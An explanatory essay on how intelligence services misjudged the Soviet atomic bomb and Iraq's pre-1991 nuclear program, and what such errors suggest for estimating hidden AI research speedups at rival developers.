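# Errors in intelligence estimates of rivals' secret programs, and what they suggest about hidden AI speedups

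## What counts as an error in estimating a secret program?

States hide their most dangerous weapons programs, and rival states' intelligence services try to estimate what is happening inside them. Some of those estimates have been too low and others too high. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury 2005) describes a report of 24 August 1949 in which American analysts gave mid-1953 as the most probable date of a Soviet atomic bomb. The Soviet Union exploded one five days after the report. Before 1991, American analysts missed most of Iraq's nuclear effort. In 2002 they reported Iraqi weapons programs that no longer existed. The WMD Commission, which the US president asked to explain the mistake, concluded that the agencies had got almost nothing right except the excessive range of Iraq's missiles.

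All three are called intelligence failures, which obscures how different they are. Comparing them requires being clear about what the analysts were estimating and what would have counted as a correct estimate.

An intelligence estimate is a judgment about something the analyst cannot confirm. Sherman Kent, who chaired the American Board of National Estimates from 1952 to 1967, wrote that "Estimating is what you do when you do not know". Friedman and Zeckhauser (2014), who quote him in *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable*, count the transcript of an intercepted telephone call as a known fact and whatever an analyst extrapolates from it, about next year or last year, as an estimate.

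The most formal American intelligence estimate is the National Intelligence Estimate (NIE), a joint written judgment of the US intelligence agencies. The Congressional Research Service, in *Intelligence Estimates*, ranks it as the highest level of strategic analysis the agencies produce. One NIE contains many separate estimates. Friedman and Zeckhauser give the example of the 2007 NIE on Iran, whose key judgments covered when Iran had halted its nuclear weapons program, whether it had restarted the program, and how much fissile material it had imported. Any of these could be wrong while the others were right, so it is confusing to ask whether the NIE as a whole was right.

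### Existence, purpose, scale, pace and date

An estimate of a secret program may answer up to five questions: whether the program exists, what it is for, how large it is, how fast it is moving, and when it will succeed. The answers are linked, since predicting when a rival will have a bomb requires some view of the size of its facilities and the pace of its work. But the questions call for different evidence. For example, a satellite photograph may show how large a building is but not what it is for.

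Purpose is hard to judge because much of the equipment is dual-use, with both peaceful and weapons applications. There may also be no secret to find. Bollfrass, writing for Good Authority, notes that whether a country wants nuclear weapons, and how fast, "might not even be known to its leaders". An analyst who doesn't report a decision that nobody has made yet has not made an error.

Analysts often deal with this by making the date conditional. In October 1965 Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee, whose reports serve much the same function as NIEs, told ministers that India could manufacture a nuclear weapon within twelve to eighteen months of deciding to do so, and that as far as it knew India had not decided. This estimated how fast India could build a weapon, but not when it would have one. In *Separating Isotope Facts from Fallacies*, Bollfrass checked this and many other American,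 British and West German assessments of India and Argentina against what historians now know. He judges that the committee had overrated India's technical capability. Across his cases, the three services usually described a country's present capabilities accurately. They did much worse on where a program was heading, and they admitted ignorance far more often about intent than about capability.

The pace of a nuclear weapons program usually depends on fissile material, the enriched uranium or plutonium in which the explosive chain reaction takes place. A uranium bomb needs the isotope uranium-235, which makes up less than one percent of natural uranium and is chemically almost identical to the rest. Enrichment raises that share by exploiting a tiny difference in mass between the atoms, over and over, in a large and expensive plant. Plutonium has to be made in a reactor. For theirs, the Soviets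 needed uranium and large quantities of heavy water or very pure graphite, as the Wilson Center notes in *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project*. A small team can design the weapon during this construction, so the fissile material tends to be ready last.

For that reason, a forecast of when a country will have a bomb is often a forecast of when it will have enough fissile material. American agencies estimated that Libya could have enough for one warhead as soon as 2007. According to Arms Control Today, the WMD Commission later found that the agencies were right that Libya was pursuing enrichment but had somewhat overestimated its ability to produce weapons. Enrichment is also a clear example of the dual-use problem. A plant that enriches uranium to a few percent uranium-235 makes fuel for power stations, and similar equipment can enrich uranium further to make bomb material.

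An estimate can be right on one question and wrong on another, as a British assessment of Argentina shows. In May 1979 British analysts described the country as approaching the capability to make nuclear weapons and found no evidence that its government intended to start a weapons program. Bollfrass calls this a fair conclusion. But Argentina had been pursuing enrichment since 1978 at a secret plant near Pilcaniyeu, and only about a dozen people in the country knew the full extent of the project. The analysts were right about the purpose of Argentina's nuclear work, but they were wrong about its scale and had no idea that the secret plant existed.

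Many scholars have since read the secret plant at Pilcaniyeu as a sign that Argentina wanted the bomb. Bollfrass thinks this reading is mistaken, though he grants that the history remains in dispute. A British analyst who had discovered the plant in 1979 might well have drawn the same inference, and so could have judged the program's scale more accurately but its purpose less accurately.

The Americans may have come closer to discovering the plant. According to a former Argentine official, a US embassy attaché asked to inspect the site because of satellite images, and his hosts staged a false visit with everything camouflaged. Intelligence services call such efforts denial and deception, meaning hiding an activity and creating false beliefs about it.

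### Names for the errors

An underestimate is a judgment that a rival's program is absent, smaller, slower or further from its goal than it is. An overestimate is the opposite error, and includes judging that a program exists when it does not. Both terms describe the program, not the number in the estimate, so analysts who expected a Soviet bomb in 1953 underestimated the program because the year they named was too late.

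Errors on yes-or-no questions have a second pair of names, borrowed from medical testing. A false negative is a failure to report something that exists, and a false positive is a report of something that doesn't. The British miss at Pilcaniyeu was a false negative. If analysts know that a program exists but expect it to finish four years later than it does, they have made an underestimate but not a false negative.

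One report can contain errors in opposite directions. An analyst may wrongly conclude that a government wants weapons and also miss half of its factories. These errors don't cancel out to make the report "about right", so we need to specify which question each error concerns, in this case an overestimate of purpose and an underestimate of scale.

### Scoring a judgment that was never certain

Most estimates are hedged, which changes what counts as an error. Friedman and Zeckhauser recommend the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability an analyst gave an event and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. An analyst who gives a claim a 70 percent chance scores 0.09 if it proves true and 0.49 if it proves false. Stating the same claim as a certainty would improve the score by only 0.09 if the claim were true, to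 a perfect 0, but worsen it by 0.51 if the claim were false, to the maximum of 1.

Dates work the same way, except that the probability spreads over many years. Suppose one analyst says that a rival will get the bomb in 1953 and gives no probability to any other year. A second analyst also thinks 1953 the most likely year but gives it only 30 percent, with 10 percent on 1950, 20 on 1951, 25 on 1952 and the remaining 15 on later years. Friedman and Zeckhauser describe a second scoring rule that suits this case. The score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the analyst gave to what happened, so 0 is perfect and larger negative numbers are worse. If the bomb comes in 1953, the first analyst scores 0 and the second about −1.20. If it comes in 1951, the first analyst scores minus infinity, having given that year no probability, and the second scores about −1.61.

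The real forecasts of the Soviet bomb included both kinds. American analysts gave mid-1953 as the most probable date and mid-1950 as the "earliest possible date." Leslie Groves, who had directed the American bomb project, predicted it would take twenty years, and President Truman thought the Soviets would never manage it, according to War on the Rocks' *(W)Archives*. If the test had come in 1951, the analysts could reasonably have said that their range covered it, while Groves and Truman would still have been wrong. The Soviets tested their bomb in August 1949, before the analysts' earliest date, so the range was wrong too.

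A forecast range can be so wide that it is rarely wrong but gives the reader almost no information, such as a forecast of a bomb "between 1950 and 2000." Friedman and Zeckhauser therefore separate calibration, which is whether things rated 70 percent likely happen about 70 percent of the time, from discrimination, which is whether the analyst gives high odds to what happens and low odds to what does not. A meteorologist who forecasts a 10 percent chance of rain every day, in a place where it rains one day in ten, has perfect calibration, but the forecasts don't help anyone choose a dry day.

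### Wrong is not the same as badly reasoned

If a general gives himself a 70 percent chance of winning a battle and loses, we cannot tell from that one battle whether he judged badly or was unlucky. The example comes from *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), which analyzes more than 60,000 probability judgments by almost 2,000 military and civilian officials from NATO allies and partners. The usual remedy is to look at many judgments together. When these officials gave a statement a 90 percent chance of being true, it was true 57 percent of the time, and luck cannot explain that gap over so many answers. They did a little better at the low end, where statements they gave a 10 percent chance were true 32 percent of the time.

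The article concludes that officials are especially prone to false positives, but it uses the term for accepting any false statement as true. Under that definition, an official who wrongly accepts the statement "this country has halted its weapons program" commits a false positive. Under the definition above, the same mistake is a false negative, because the official has missed a program that exists. The survey also measured quick intuitions, mostly about current affairs, and no agency had drafted or reviewed the answers. So although the survey is good evidence of overconfidence, it is weak evidence that intelligence services overrate their rivals' programs.

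Estimates of secret weapons programs can rarely be judged over a large number of cases, because the cases are few and governments keep many of the estimates classified. Readers can instead examine whether the analysts used the evidence they had, considered other explanations, and matched their confidence to the strength of what they knew. Sound reasoning doesn't guarantee a correct estimate, and poor reasoning sometimes produces one. In 1969, British analysts predicted that India would not develop a nuclear capability within five years. India exploded a nuclear device five years and four months later, so the forecast was correct by four months, but the analysts had been wrong to think India unlikely to use the option it was keeping open.

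Iraq in 2002 raises the opposite possibility, that a defensible judgment turned out to be false. Wolf, in *Looking Backward and Forward*, argues that the evidence for Iraqi weapons could support only a high probability, and that the failure to find any does not by itself prove the probability wrong. This logic is sound, but it defends only those who spoke in probabilities, and George Tenet, then head of the CIA, used the words "slam dunk". The political scientist Robert Jervis takes a position that seems more exact.

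(Correction to the sentence just above, which I garbled: it should read "The political scientist Robert Jervis takes a more exact position.")

The Hudson Institute's *The Slippery Nature of Secrets* reports his view that the agencies' reading of Saddam Hussein was "very plausible, much more so than the alternatives", and that their real failure was stating it with too much certainty. If he is right, the analysts could have reasoned better and still leaned towards the wrong answer.

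### Why anyone compares AI developers with weapons programs

AI research automation is the use of AI systems to do parts of the work of developing better ones. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides that work into choosing research ideas, designing experiments, running them and analyzing the results. The automation can range from a program that suggests hypotheses to teams of artificial researchers that carry out every step. Internal deployment is a developer's use of an AI system inside the company, often before or without a public release. Internal speedup is how many times faster a developer makes AI progress with its own AI systems than it would without them. At a speedup of two, the developer needs six months to make progress that would otherwise take a year.

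According to Chan and colleagues, a large speedup would matter to outsiders because dangerous capabilities, including some relevant to weapons of mass destruction, could arrive before defenses or public institutions were ready. AI systems that improve AI might speed up their own further improvement, and many copies could work in parallel as long as there was enough computing power. Chan and colleagues treat all this as uncertain, and note that shortages of computing power and the difficulty of fitting new tools into real work could reduce the effect.

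A government or competitor that wants to know whether AI is secretly speeding up a rival company's research has a task much like Kent's. The work is secret, and the tools are dual-use, since a system that writes code for paying customers can also write code for the next model. Direct evidence is thin. Chan and colleagues point out that benchmark scores may not translate into real productivity gains, and that some of the better measures may be too commercially sensitive to share beyond auditors and government officials. For weapons programs, unlike for AI so far, there is a long record of outside judgments that later events, inspectors and archives have checked.

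The comparison with AI is weakest on whether a program exists. Iraq denied its nuclear weapons effort, whereas leading AI companies announce that they plan to automate their own research, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, expects an automated AI researcher by 2028. Outsiders cannot readily see the scale and pace of this work, and no event like a nuclear test will later settle how fast a company was moving.

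## Why did American analysts expect the Soviet atomic bomb in 1953 rather than 1949?

The Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949 at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan. Within four weeks, American scientists had confirmed the explosion and dated it to within a few days. The size of the forecasting error is therefore clear, but its causes are harder to explain. The analysts had better evidence than their estimates suggest, and declassified reports show that they considered some of it and set it aside.

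### The estimates from 1946 to 1949

The estimates came from the Office of Reports and Estimates (ORE), which did analysis for the CIA and, before 1947, for its predecessor. Its nuclear specialists were physicists and engineers, many of whom had done intelligence work for the Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb program. Steury dates their first judgment to 31 October 1946, in one paragraph of a general report on Soviet weapons. They expected a bomb between 1950 and 1953, and warned that such forecasts were "at best educated guesswork".

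In December 1947 American analysts doubted that the Soviets could build a bomb before 1953, thought it almost certain that they could not do so before 1951, and declined to name a most probable date. In July 1948 the CIA's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, told President Truman in *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* that mid-1950 was the earliest date "remotely possible" and that mid-1953 was the most probable. He admitted that nobody could determine the project's exact status, and that the analysts had to project forward from American, British and Canadian experience. The intelligence staffs of the State Department, the Army and the Air Force agreed with the estimate, as did the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of American nuclear work.

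A year later the Joint Nuclear Energy Intelligence Committee's *Status of the U.S.S.R. Atomic Energy Project* (1949), dated 1 July, gave the same two dates. Over three years, the analysts had narrowed a four-year range to 1953, the year in it furthest from the actual date of 1949. Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee came closer, forecasting January 1951. Groves's estimate of twenty years, counted from 1945, was about sixteen years too long.

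Historians differ on when the Americans last issued the old estimate. Steury says it last appeared in the report of 24 August 1949. But an intelligence memorandum of 20 September 1949, three weeks after the test, still gives mid-1950 as the earliest possible date and mid-1953 as the most probable. The CIA (1994) published it in a volume of documents on the agency's early years. Burr (2009), of the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified records, points out that the memorandum was dated three days before Truman told the public about the Soviet bomb.

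By then the Air Force had evidence of a Soviet test. On 3 September one of its weather planes, flying from Japan to Alaska, collected radioactive debris on its filters. This was the 112th alarm from a detection system that had begun routine operation that spring, and the previous 111 all had natural causes. American and British planes then collected more samples, and the Navy found debris in rainwater. Chemists identified the products of recent nuclear fission, while meteorologists traced the air back to Asia. The scientists concluded that the Soviets had exploded a plutonium bomb in the last days of August.

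Burr recounts in *National Security Archive Publishes New Documents on the First Soviet Nuclear Test* that Hillenkoetter gave Truman a report on 9 September about abnormal radioactivity over the northern Pacific. The report gave an atomic explosion in Asia as the first possible cause. Eleven days later, Hillenkoetter's own agency issued the memorandum with the old dates. Burr thinks that ORE's analysts had lost touch with scientific intelligence. They may also not have been told, since hardly anyone without a special clearance knew what the detection unit did.

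The CIA issued a corrected version of its September memorandum on 25 October, titled *Estimate of Status of Atomic Warfare in the USSR* (1949). The September memorandum had described the Soviet plutonium reactors as still being designed or built. For the corrected version, the analysts worked backwards from the explosion and concluded that at least one reactor had been running since about October 1948.

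### "An error of a few months"

Hillenkoetter defended the estimate on 17 October 1949 before the congressional committee that oversaw atomic energy. According to Burr's account of the transcript, he said that the agency had been wrong by only a "few months" and that he did not think it had been surprised. The chairman, Senator Brien McMahon, then read out the estimate's most probable date, mid-1953. Senator Eugene Milliken called it a "very bad mis-estimate". Representative Chester Holifield sided with Hillenkoetter, saying that nobody could order intelligence from Russia the way one orders groceries.

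Hillenkoetter measured the error from mid-1950, ten months after the test, though he had called that date only remotely possible in his memorandum to Truman. The error was three years and ten months when measured from mid-1953, the date he had called most probable. The corrected memorandum of 25 October also compared the test only with the mid-1950 date.

His defence has some merit, since an official who had prepared for the earliest date would have been less than a year late. But nothing in the estimates encouraged anyone to do that. A State Department note attached to the July 1949 estimate explained that the analysts had assumed the Soviets would solve their remaining problems reasonably quickly, because military planners used these reports and preferred to be safe. A reader of the note could reasonably have concluded that the bomb would probably come later than estimated.

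After the test, American estimates of the Soviet stockpile were too high, as estimates of Soviet bombers and missiles would later be. In June 1950 a joint committee of the intelligence agencies, whose report is in the CIA volume, expected the Soviets to have 25 to 45 bombs by mid-1951. At the end of that year, according to Burr, the Soviets had only a handful of bombs they could deliver.

### Uranium, export controls and the American timetable

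ORE's specialists had hoped to follow Soviet nuclear research mainly through published papers, with some help from spies. That quickly proved impossible because the Soviet interior ministry ran the nuclear plants directly and had built them deep inside the country. By March 1948, CIA officers abroad were reporting that no useful scientific information was coming out of the Soviet Union. So the analysts turned to things they thought they could measure from outside, above all uranium ore.

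The United States had almost all the known high-grade ore, which was at least half uranium, while Soviet ore often contained only 1 or 2 percent. The Americans and British had also set up an organization to buy up uranium elsewhere, and Steury writes that from 1946 Western governments restricted exports of any equipment that might help process it. Analysts used prewar geological surveys to estimate Soviet reserves and arrived at a low figure. According to Steury, by 1946 the Soviets were already mining deposits in the Urals for which the analysts had no direct evidence, and this ore was good enough, though poorer than the American ore.

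This figure limited the rest of the estimate. ORE judged that the shortage of good ore cancelled any advantage the Soviets had gained from the German scientists they had recruited or from what they had stolen from the Manhattan Project.

However, a country's total uranium supply mainly limits how many bombs it can make. The supply is a much weaker guide to when the country will make its first bomb, which needs only a small part of the total. In the 1948 memorandum to Truman, for example, Hillenkoetter reported that earlier figures for Soviet uranium had been too low, and he raised the estimate of future bomb production accordingly. He gave a maximum Soviet stockpile for 1955 of 20 bombs if the first came in 1953, or 50 if it came in 1950. But he left the most probable date for the first bomb in 1953. The British committee also based its forecast mainly on scarce uranium, and it put the first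 bomb in January 1951.

American analysts based their earliest date for a Soviet bomb on the American timetable. In a report of 1 June 1947, they judged that the Soviets had at best a very small experimental reactor, which put them where the Americans had been in December 1942. As a worst case, they assumed the Soviets would progress from there as fast as the Americans, who had tested their bomb two years and seven months later, in July 1945. Adding that interval to June 1947 gives January 1950, which the analysts called the "absolute lower limit" for a single bomb.

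The Soviets beat this limit by four months, but the June 1947 calculation was still the most accurate of ORE's forecasts. The later ones were worse because the analysts assumed the Soviets would be slower than the Americans had been. This counts against Steury's conclusion that American experience was not a valid guide to the Soviet timetable.

Analysts expected a slower pace partly because of the export controls. In March 1948 an American report described Soviet atomic plants as running close to capacity because they lacked laboratory and experimental equipment. Steury says the report relied heavily on the assumption that the controls were working. He thinks this belief in Soviet commercial isolation probably explains why analysts moved their forecast later, to 1953. They seem to have had little evidence that the controls were holding the program back.

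The controls also could not affect supplies that the Soviets already held. In July 1949, American analysts estimated that the Soviets were producing 570 to 850 tons of uranium oxide a year. They attributed more than four-fifths of this, 470 to 700 tons, to sources outside the Soviet Union, mostly mines in Saxony (in the Soviet zone of Germany) and Czechoslovakia, both of which Moscow controlled.

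By the summer of 1949 the analysts had some firm evidence, but it misled them too. Plutonium reactors used either heavy water or pure graphite to slow neutrons down, and the State Department note described "definite proof" of a large Soviet program to make heavy water. According to the note, if the Soviets used only heavy-water reactors, their limited stock of heavy water would delay a bomb until at least mid-1951. (McDonnell, in a review of a book discussed below, gives mid-1951 as the agency's earliest date, without this condition.) There were "not even low grade rumors" of suitable Soviet graphite, although the committee did not rule it out.

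The plutonium in the first Soviet bomb came from a graphite reactor. The Wilson Center reports that Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet program, told Stalin in 1946 that they had chosen graphite because it was quicker. So the Americans had found good evidence of a real program, but not of the one that produced the bomb.

### The calcium from Bitterfeld

The best evidence that the Soviets were further ahead came from a chemical works at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany. In December 1946 a chemical engineer from the works reported that it had begun to produce 500 kilograms of distilled calcium metal a day and was sending it to the Soviet Union. By mid-January 1947 the works was shipping 30 tons a month, while the entire United States was making three to five tons a year.

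Very pure calcium can be used to extract uranium metal from its compounds by combining with the other elements. Steury writes that so much calcium of such purity had no non-nuclear use. American calculations suggested that 30 tons of calcium a month was enough to produce up to 60 tons of uranium metal.

In their June 1947 report, ORE analysts wrote that the calcium appeared to point to two plutonium reactors with a total power of 500 megawatts. But they estimated that the Soviets had 514 tons of uranium oxide in hand and 2,200 tons of uranium in reserve, and concluded that this was not enough ore for a project of that size. They also had information that the program was going badly and that the Soviets had made too little uranium metal for more than a very small reactor. So they kept their reserve estimate and rejected the inference from the calcium.

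The analysts reasonably noticed that their figures conflicted. At 60 tons of uranium a month, the Soviets would use up their estimated ore reserves in less than four years, and few governments would build reactors with so little ore. But the analysts should have taken more seriously the possibility that their reserve estimate was wrong. Even if it was right, four years of uranium would have been ample for a first bomb.

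More evidence arrived after the June report. A source at Bitterfeld obtained shipping papers for three rail cars of calcium that left on 26 July 1947 for Elektrostal, a town east of Moscow. The CIA knew about Elektrostal from Adolf Krebs, a German physicist who had interviewed for a job there in 1946 and then escaped to the West. He had reported that a German team under Nikolaus Riehl was producing uranium there on an industrial scale. Later in 1947 the CIA tested calcium from Bitterfeld and found it suitable for making uranium. Wartime aerial photographs of the works there also supported the source's production figures.

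In June 1947 ORE had thought a Soviet bomb possible by January 1950, but in December it was almost certain that there would be none before 1951. One possible reason for the change is a report, cited in the 1948 memorandum to Truman, that the highest Soviet authority had been seriously disturbed by the lack of progress in the summer of 1947. The report could well have been true, but leaders often complain about the pace of projects they badly want, and such complaints reveal little about how far a project has got.

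### Espionage and knowing that a bomb would work

The Soviets had several kinds of help that the Americans had lacked. Some of it was public, such as the official account of the Manhattan Project that the US government published in 1945. The Soviets also knew that a bomb would work, which the Americans had not known when they began. That made the enormous cost easier to justify, and a failed experiment gave the Soviets no reason to doubt that a bomb was possible.

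The Soviets also had spies inside the Manhattan Project. Burr estimates that the spies saved them a year or two, but Jackson writes in the introduction to *Book Review Roundtable* (Jackson, Gallagher and colleagues) that scholars remain divided on how much espionage hastened the Soviet bomb. If Burr's figure is right, the Soviets would have tested a bomb between August 1950 and August 1951 without their spies. The British forecast would then have been about right, but the American one would still have been around two years late or more. On Burr's figure, espionage therefore explains at most about half of the American error.

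ORE did not think the Soviets had gained anything from espionage. Steury found the same view in a July 1950 estimate, when Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had spied for the Soviets at Los Alamos, was already under arrest. When Senator Edwin Johnson asked at the October 1949 hearing how the Soviets could "stumble on to the very best way" without help, Hillenkoetter praised Soviet science.

### Competing explanations

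Henry Lowenhaupt, a CIA scientist at the time, blamed hubris for the failure to use the Bitterfeld evidence. Steury suggests that the analysts, as scientists, were used to hard data and may have been uncomfortable with information from secret sources. This explanation does not fit the case very well, because the Bitterfeld evidence included production figures, freight documents and metal that chemists had tested, while the estimate of uranium reserves was a guess based on old surveys. The analysts may have trusted the guess more because it came from geologists rather than informants. Willard Machle, who directed scientific intelligence at the CIA, complained a month after the test that estimates of Soviet uranium had rested entirely on "geologic reasoning".

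Steury also thinks that ORE may not have paid enough attention. None of the roughly 80 estimates it produced between 1946 and 1949 was devoted to the Soviet bomb. The Berlin blockade and the possibility of a communist victory in the Italian elections seemed more urgent. Inattention may explain why nobody reopened the question, but it cannot explain the original mistake. The June 1947 report shows that ORE's specialists had considered the calcium reports in detail, although Burr writes that ORE failed to consider them. Even with more study, they might have reached the same answer as long as they trusted the reserve figure.

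The historian Vince Houghton blames the way the intelligence work was organized. In *The Nuclear Spies*, he compares the Soviet case with the wartime effort against Germany, in which Groves controlled all atomic intelligence and the Americans correctly established that Germany had no bomb. After the war this system broke up into competing agencies, and Houghton thinks a central authority would have done better.

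The reviewers in the roundtable find this unconvincing. McDonnell argues that the Americans learned the truth about Germany because they invaded it, which let them question German scientists and search their laboratories. They could do neither in the Soviet Union. Rovner adds that central control helps only if someone in government has a better estimate that isn't reaching the people who need it, and Houghton's evidence suggests that nobody did. Gallagher argues that a tightly controlled operation tends to take on its leader's biases, so one run by someone like Groves would have been less likely to find the truth about the Soviet program than about the German one.

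The documents support the reviewers. No other agency was withholding the calcium evidence from the specialists who rejected it, and in 1948 the main agencies all agreed on the wrong date. Divided organization better explains the memorandum of 20 September 1949, in which the CIA was still forecasting a Soviet bomb when the Air Force already had evidence of one.

Many Americans also thought poorly of Soviet science and industry. In 1945 Groves asked American industrialists how long the Soviets would need to copy the American plants. A DuPont official told him that Soviet workers were so unskilled that they let machinery "pound itself to death", according to War on the Rocks. A Union Carbide executive said that the Soviets would need at least ten years to build a gas diffusion plant for enriching uranium without American knowledge. In 1948 Groves wrote that the Soviets would need at least a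 decade to build a bomb even with the complete American blueprints.

But Walter Carpenter, the president of DuPont, gave Groves a much closer answer. He thought the Soviets would need at least four or five years to build a plant like the one at Hanford, which made American plutonium, if they already had the basic plans. Counting from mid-1945, that gives a date between mid-1949 and mid-1950. The Americans had tried several methods of making bomb material at the same time because they did not know which would work. The Soviets needed only one, and they used plutonium for their first bomb.

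Jackson and colleagues report that in 1945 several scientists and diplomats predicted that the Soviets could test a bomb by 1949, but they had little influence on policy after the war. Houghton says that the scientists had alienated officials by campaigning for international control of atomic energy. Gallagher says that Groves and his allies pushed them out on purpose, because the belief that the Soviets were far behind supported the case for keeping the American monopoly. She may be right about the motive, but one of her main examples, the removal of J. Robert Oppenheimer's security clearance, happened in 1954, so it cannot explain a mistake made in the 1940s.

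Contempt for Soviet abilities explains the forecasts of Groves and Truman well, but ORE's less well. Its analysts knew that the Soviets had good German scientists and expected a Soviet bomb within a few years. Their main mistake was to treat an uncertain estimate of uranium reserves as a fact and use it to reject evidence that should have made them doubt the estimate.

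## Why was so much of Iraq's weapons effort missed before 1991?

American analysts had less evidence about Iraq's nuclear program than they'd had about the Soviet bomb, where they set good evidence aside. Most of what they had on Iraq concerned a part of the program that was not the most advanced. In November 1990, three months after Iraq invaded Kuwait, the US intelligence agencies judged that Iraq would probably not have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s. According to the WMD Commission's *Case Study* of Iraq, they judged this because they had not detected a formal, coordinated nuclear weapons program.

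Iraq did have a nuclear weapons program. *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons* (Albright 1997) reports that Iraq later told inspectors it had formally decided to build nuclear weapons in 1988 and planned to finish the first one by the summer of 1991. Albright took part in the inspections.

### What analysts believed in 1990

*Early Western Assessments*, from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), reports that early that year, Western intelligence services already suspected Iraq of seeking a nuclear weapon. They had seen signs that Iraq was buying nuclear equipment through front companies. They were certain that it intended to build a secret enrichment plant using gas centrifuges, fast-spinning cylinders in which the heavier uranium atoms drift to the outside. They also knew that Iraq had obtained confidential German centrifuge documents,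 though it had no nuclear power stations to fuel. But they thought the centrifuge work was at an early stage and that Iraq was unlikely to build a weapon before 1995 without significant foreign help.

American defense analysts reached a similar view in *Iraqi Military Developments Through 1992*, apparently written in 1989. They expected no nuclear device before the mid to late 1990s, because Iraq lacked the expertise and a ready supply of fissile material.

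One faster route was already under public discussion. On 29 November 1990, Marvin Feuerwerger wrote in the Washington Institute's *Iraq's Nuclear Program* that, according to the most trustworthy estimates, Iraq could build a primitive bomb within a few months from enriched uranium it had obtained from France. It would have to be delivered by truck. He estimated that a sophisticated capability was several years away, but warned that the United States did not know how far the program had got. Anyone who thought Iraq might seize the French uranium had reason to expect a bomb well before the late 1990s.

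### What the inspectors found

A US-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait in early 1991. The ceasefire terms required Iraq to declare its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programs and let United Nations inspectors dismantle them. A new UN Special Commission oversaw the work, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carried out the nuclear inspections.

Davis and Kay, two of the nuclear inspectors, estimated in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* (1992) that the program had employed 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers and cost perhaps $5 billion to $10 billion over ten years. On 16 January 1991, just before the bombing began, the coalition's target list contained two nuclear sites. Inspectors eventually found more than twenty, according to FAS. The General Accounting Office reported that wartime damage assessments credited the coalition with destroying 16 of 21 nuclear,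 biological and chemical sites. Those assessments could cover only sites the planners knew about.

The American agencies later acknowledged that Iraq's nuclear program went "far beyond" what any intelligence organization had assessed. The WMD Commission found that the surprise influenced the agencies' judgments of Iraq for years.

The most important site was Tarmiya, Iraq's main enrichment plant, on the Tigris north of Baghdad. During the war, analysts identified it as a possible centrifuge plant or missile factory. Davis and Kay recount that an American plane, diverted from another mission, hit the largest building with a few rockets. Reconnaissance then showed hundreds of people carrying equipment out. The coalition took this as proof that the site was important and, still not knowing how the plant worked, destroyed it in heavy raids, along with a site at Ash Sharqat in northern Iraq that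 had identical buildings.

When inspectors reached Tarmiya in May 1991, they found a main hall of about 80 by 120 meters with more than a hundred large transformers beside it, fed by a 175-megawatt substation. They could see that the site was not a centrifuge plant or a missile factory. So much electricity suggested electromagnetic isotope separation, which enriches uranium in machines called calutrons. While the team was in the country, a man fled Iraq and claimed to have worked as an electrical engineer on a huge project of this kind. His testimony made the layout of both sites much easier to understand.

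Iraq still tried to hide the machines. Reconnaissance had shown trucks carrying large round objects, possibly parts of magnets, which the Iraqis kept burying and digging up. On 23 June guards kept the inspectors out of a base where the inspectors had photographed boxed equipment through the fence. When the guards let them in three days later, the base was empty. On 28 June the inspectors arrived at another compound without notice. The guards again refused them entry but let some of them climb a water tower, from which they saw about a hundred trucks leaving at the back. Some inspectors drove around the compound and photographed the convoy while Iraqi security men fired at them.

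Under heavy UN pressure, Iraq declared its enrichment programs but denied that it had ever meant to build a weapon. In September, a team led by Kay disproved this with records it found in two Baghdad buildings. The records included calculations for an implosion bomb, in which explosives squeeze the fissile material until a chain reaction starts. Iraqi forces held the team in a parking lot for four days before the two sides agreed to copy the papers. The roughly 70,000 pages linked the weapons work to Al Atheer, a site inspectors had already visited without being able to prove its purpose.

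### How a calutron works, and why analysts overlooked it

A calutron separates atoms by mass. Inside a vacuum chamber, an ion source gives vaporized uranium atoms an electric charge. A voltage accelerates them into a beam, and a large magnet bends the beam into an arc. Uranium-235 atoms are lighter than uranium-238 atoms, so they follow a slightly tighter arc and land in a separate collector.

If the atoms have the same charge and pass through the same voltage and magnetic field, the radius of the arc is proportional to the square root of the mass. An atom of uranium-238 is about 1.3 percent heavier than one of uranium-235, so its arc is about 0.6 percent wider. The main separators at Tarmiya had a beam radius of 1,200 millimeters, so the two beams would be only about 15 millimeters apart after half a circle. The beams also spread as they travel, so each collector catches some of the wrong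 atoms, and the product has to go through a second machine to reach bomb grade.

Each separator's output is small because its beam carries very little material. Albright calculates that one large separator, running as designed, would have collected about 2,000 grams of uranium a month, including about 14 grams of uranium-235. Operators also had to stop the machine to remove what it had collected. Iraq therefore planned 70 large separators and 20 smaller ones at Tarmiya. Together they were supposed to make 15 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium a year, roughly enough for one bomb.

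The United States used calutrons to enrich uranium for the Hiroshima bomb, then switched to cheaper methods and declassified much of the technology. Calutrons make no sense for producing electricity because, according to FAS's *Iraqi Nuclear Weapons*, enriching uranium for a power station with them takes about five times as much energy as the station would get from the uranium.

After Israel bombed the Osirak reactor, which Iraq had bought from France, in 1981, Iraqi scientists compared ways of enriching uranium at home. Albright reports that they preferred calutrons partly because the physics had been published and the main equipment was not on export control lists. Iraqi engineers could build the prototypes themselves, and one broken calutron would not stop the others. Davis and Kay add that Iraq had plenty of cheap hydroelectric power, much of it unused.

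Davis and Kay call the failure to consider calutrons a major error, which intelligence agencies, the IAEA and independent experts all made. Even after inspectors began to understand what Tarmiya was, some specialists found it hard to believe that Iraq had relied so heavily on such an unpromising method. They seem to have asked which method a modern nuclear industry would choose, but a government that wanted a few bombs and could spend billions in secret had reason to choose differently.

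In *Iraq's calutrons*, the physicist Gsponer (2001) writes that he concluded in 1979 that Iraq meant to use the method. But he didn't write this up until 1995, four years after the discovery, so it is weak evidence that the agencies could have known.

How Iraq bought its equipment probably matters more. Western services followed the centrifuge program largely through its purchases, and centrifuges needed special steel and machine tools that Western governments tried to control. According to Albright, German experts gave Iraq secret drawings and technical reports. Iraqi engineers also trained at the German company Interatom, which cancelled a second series of courses in 1990 because the West German government had become suspicious.

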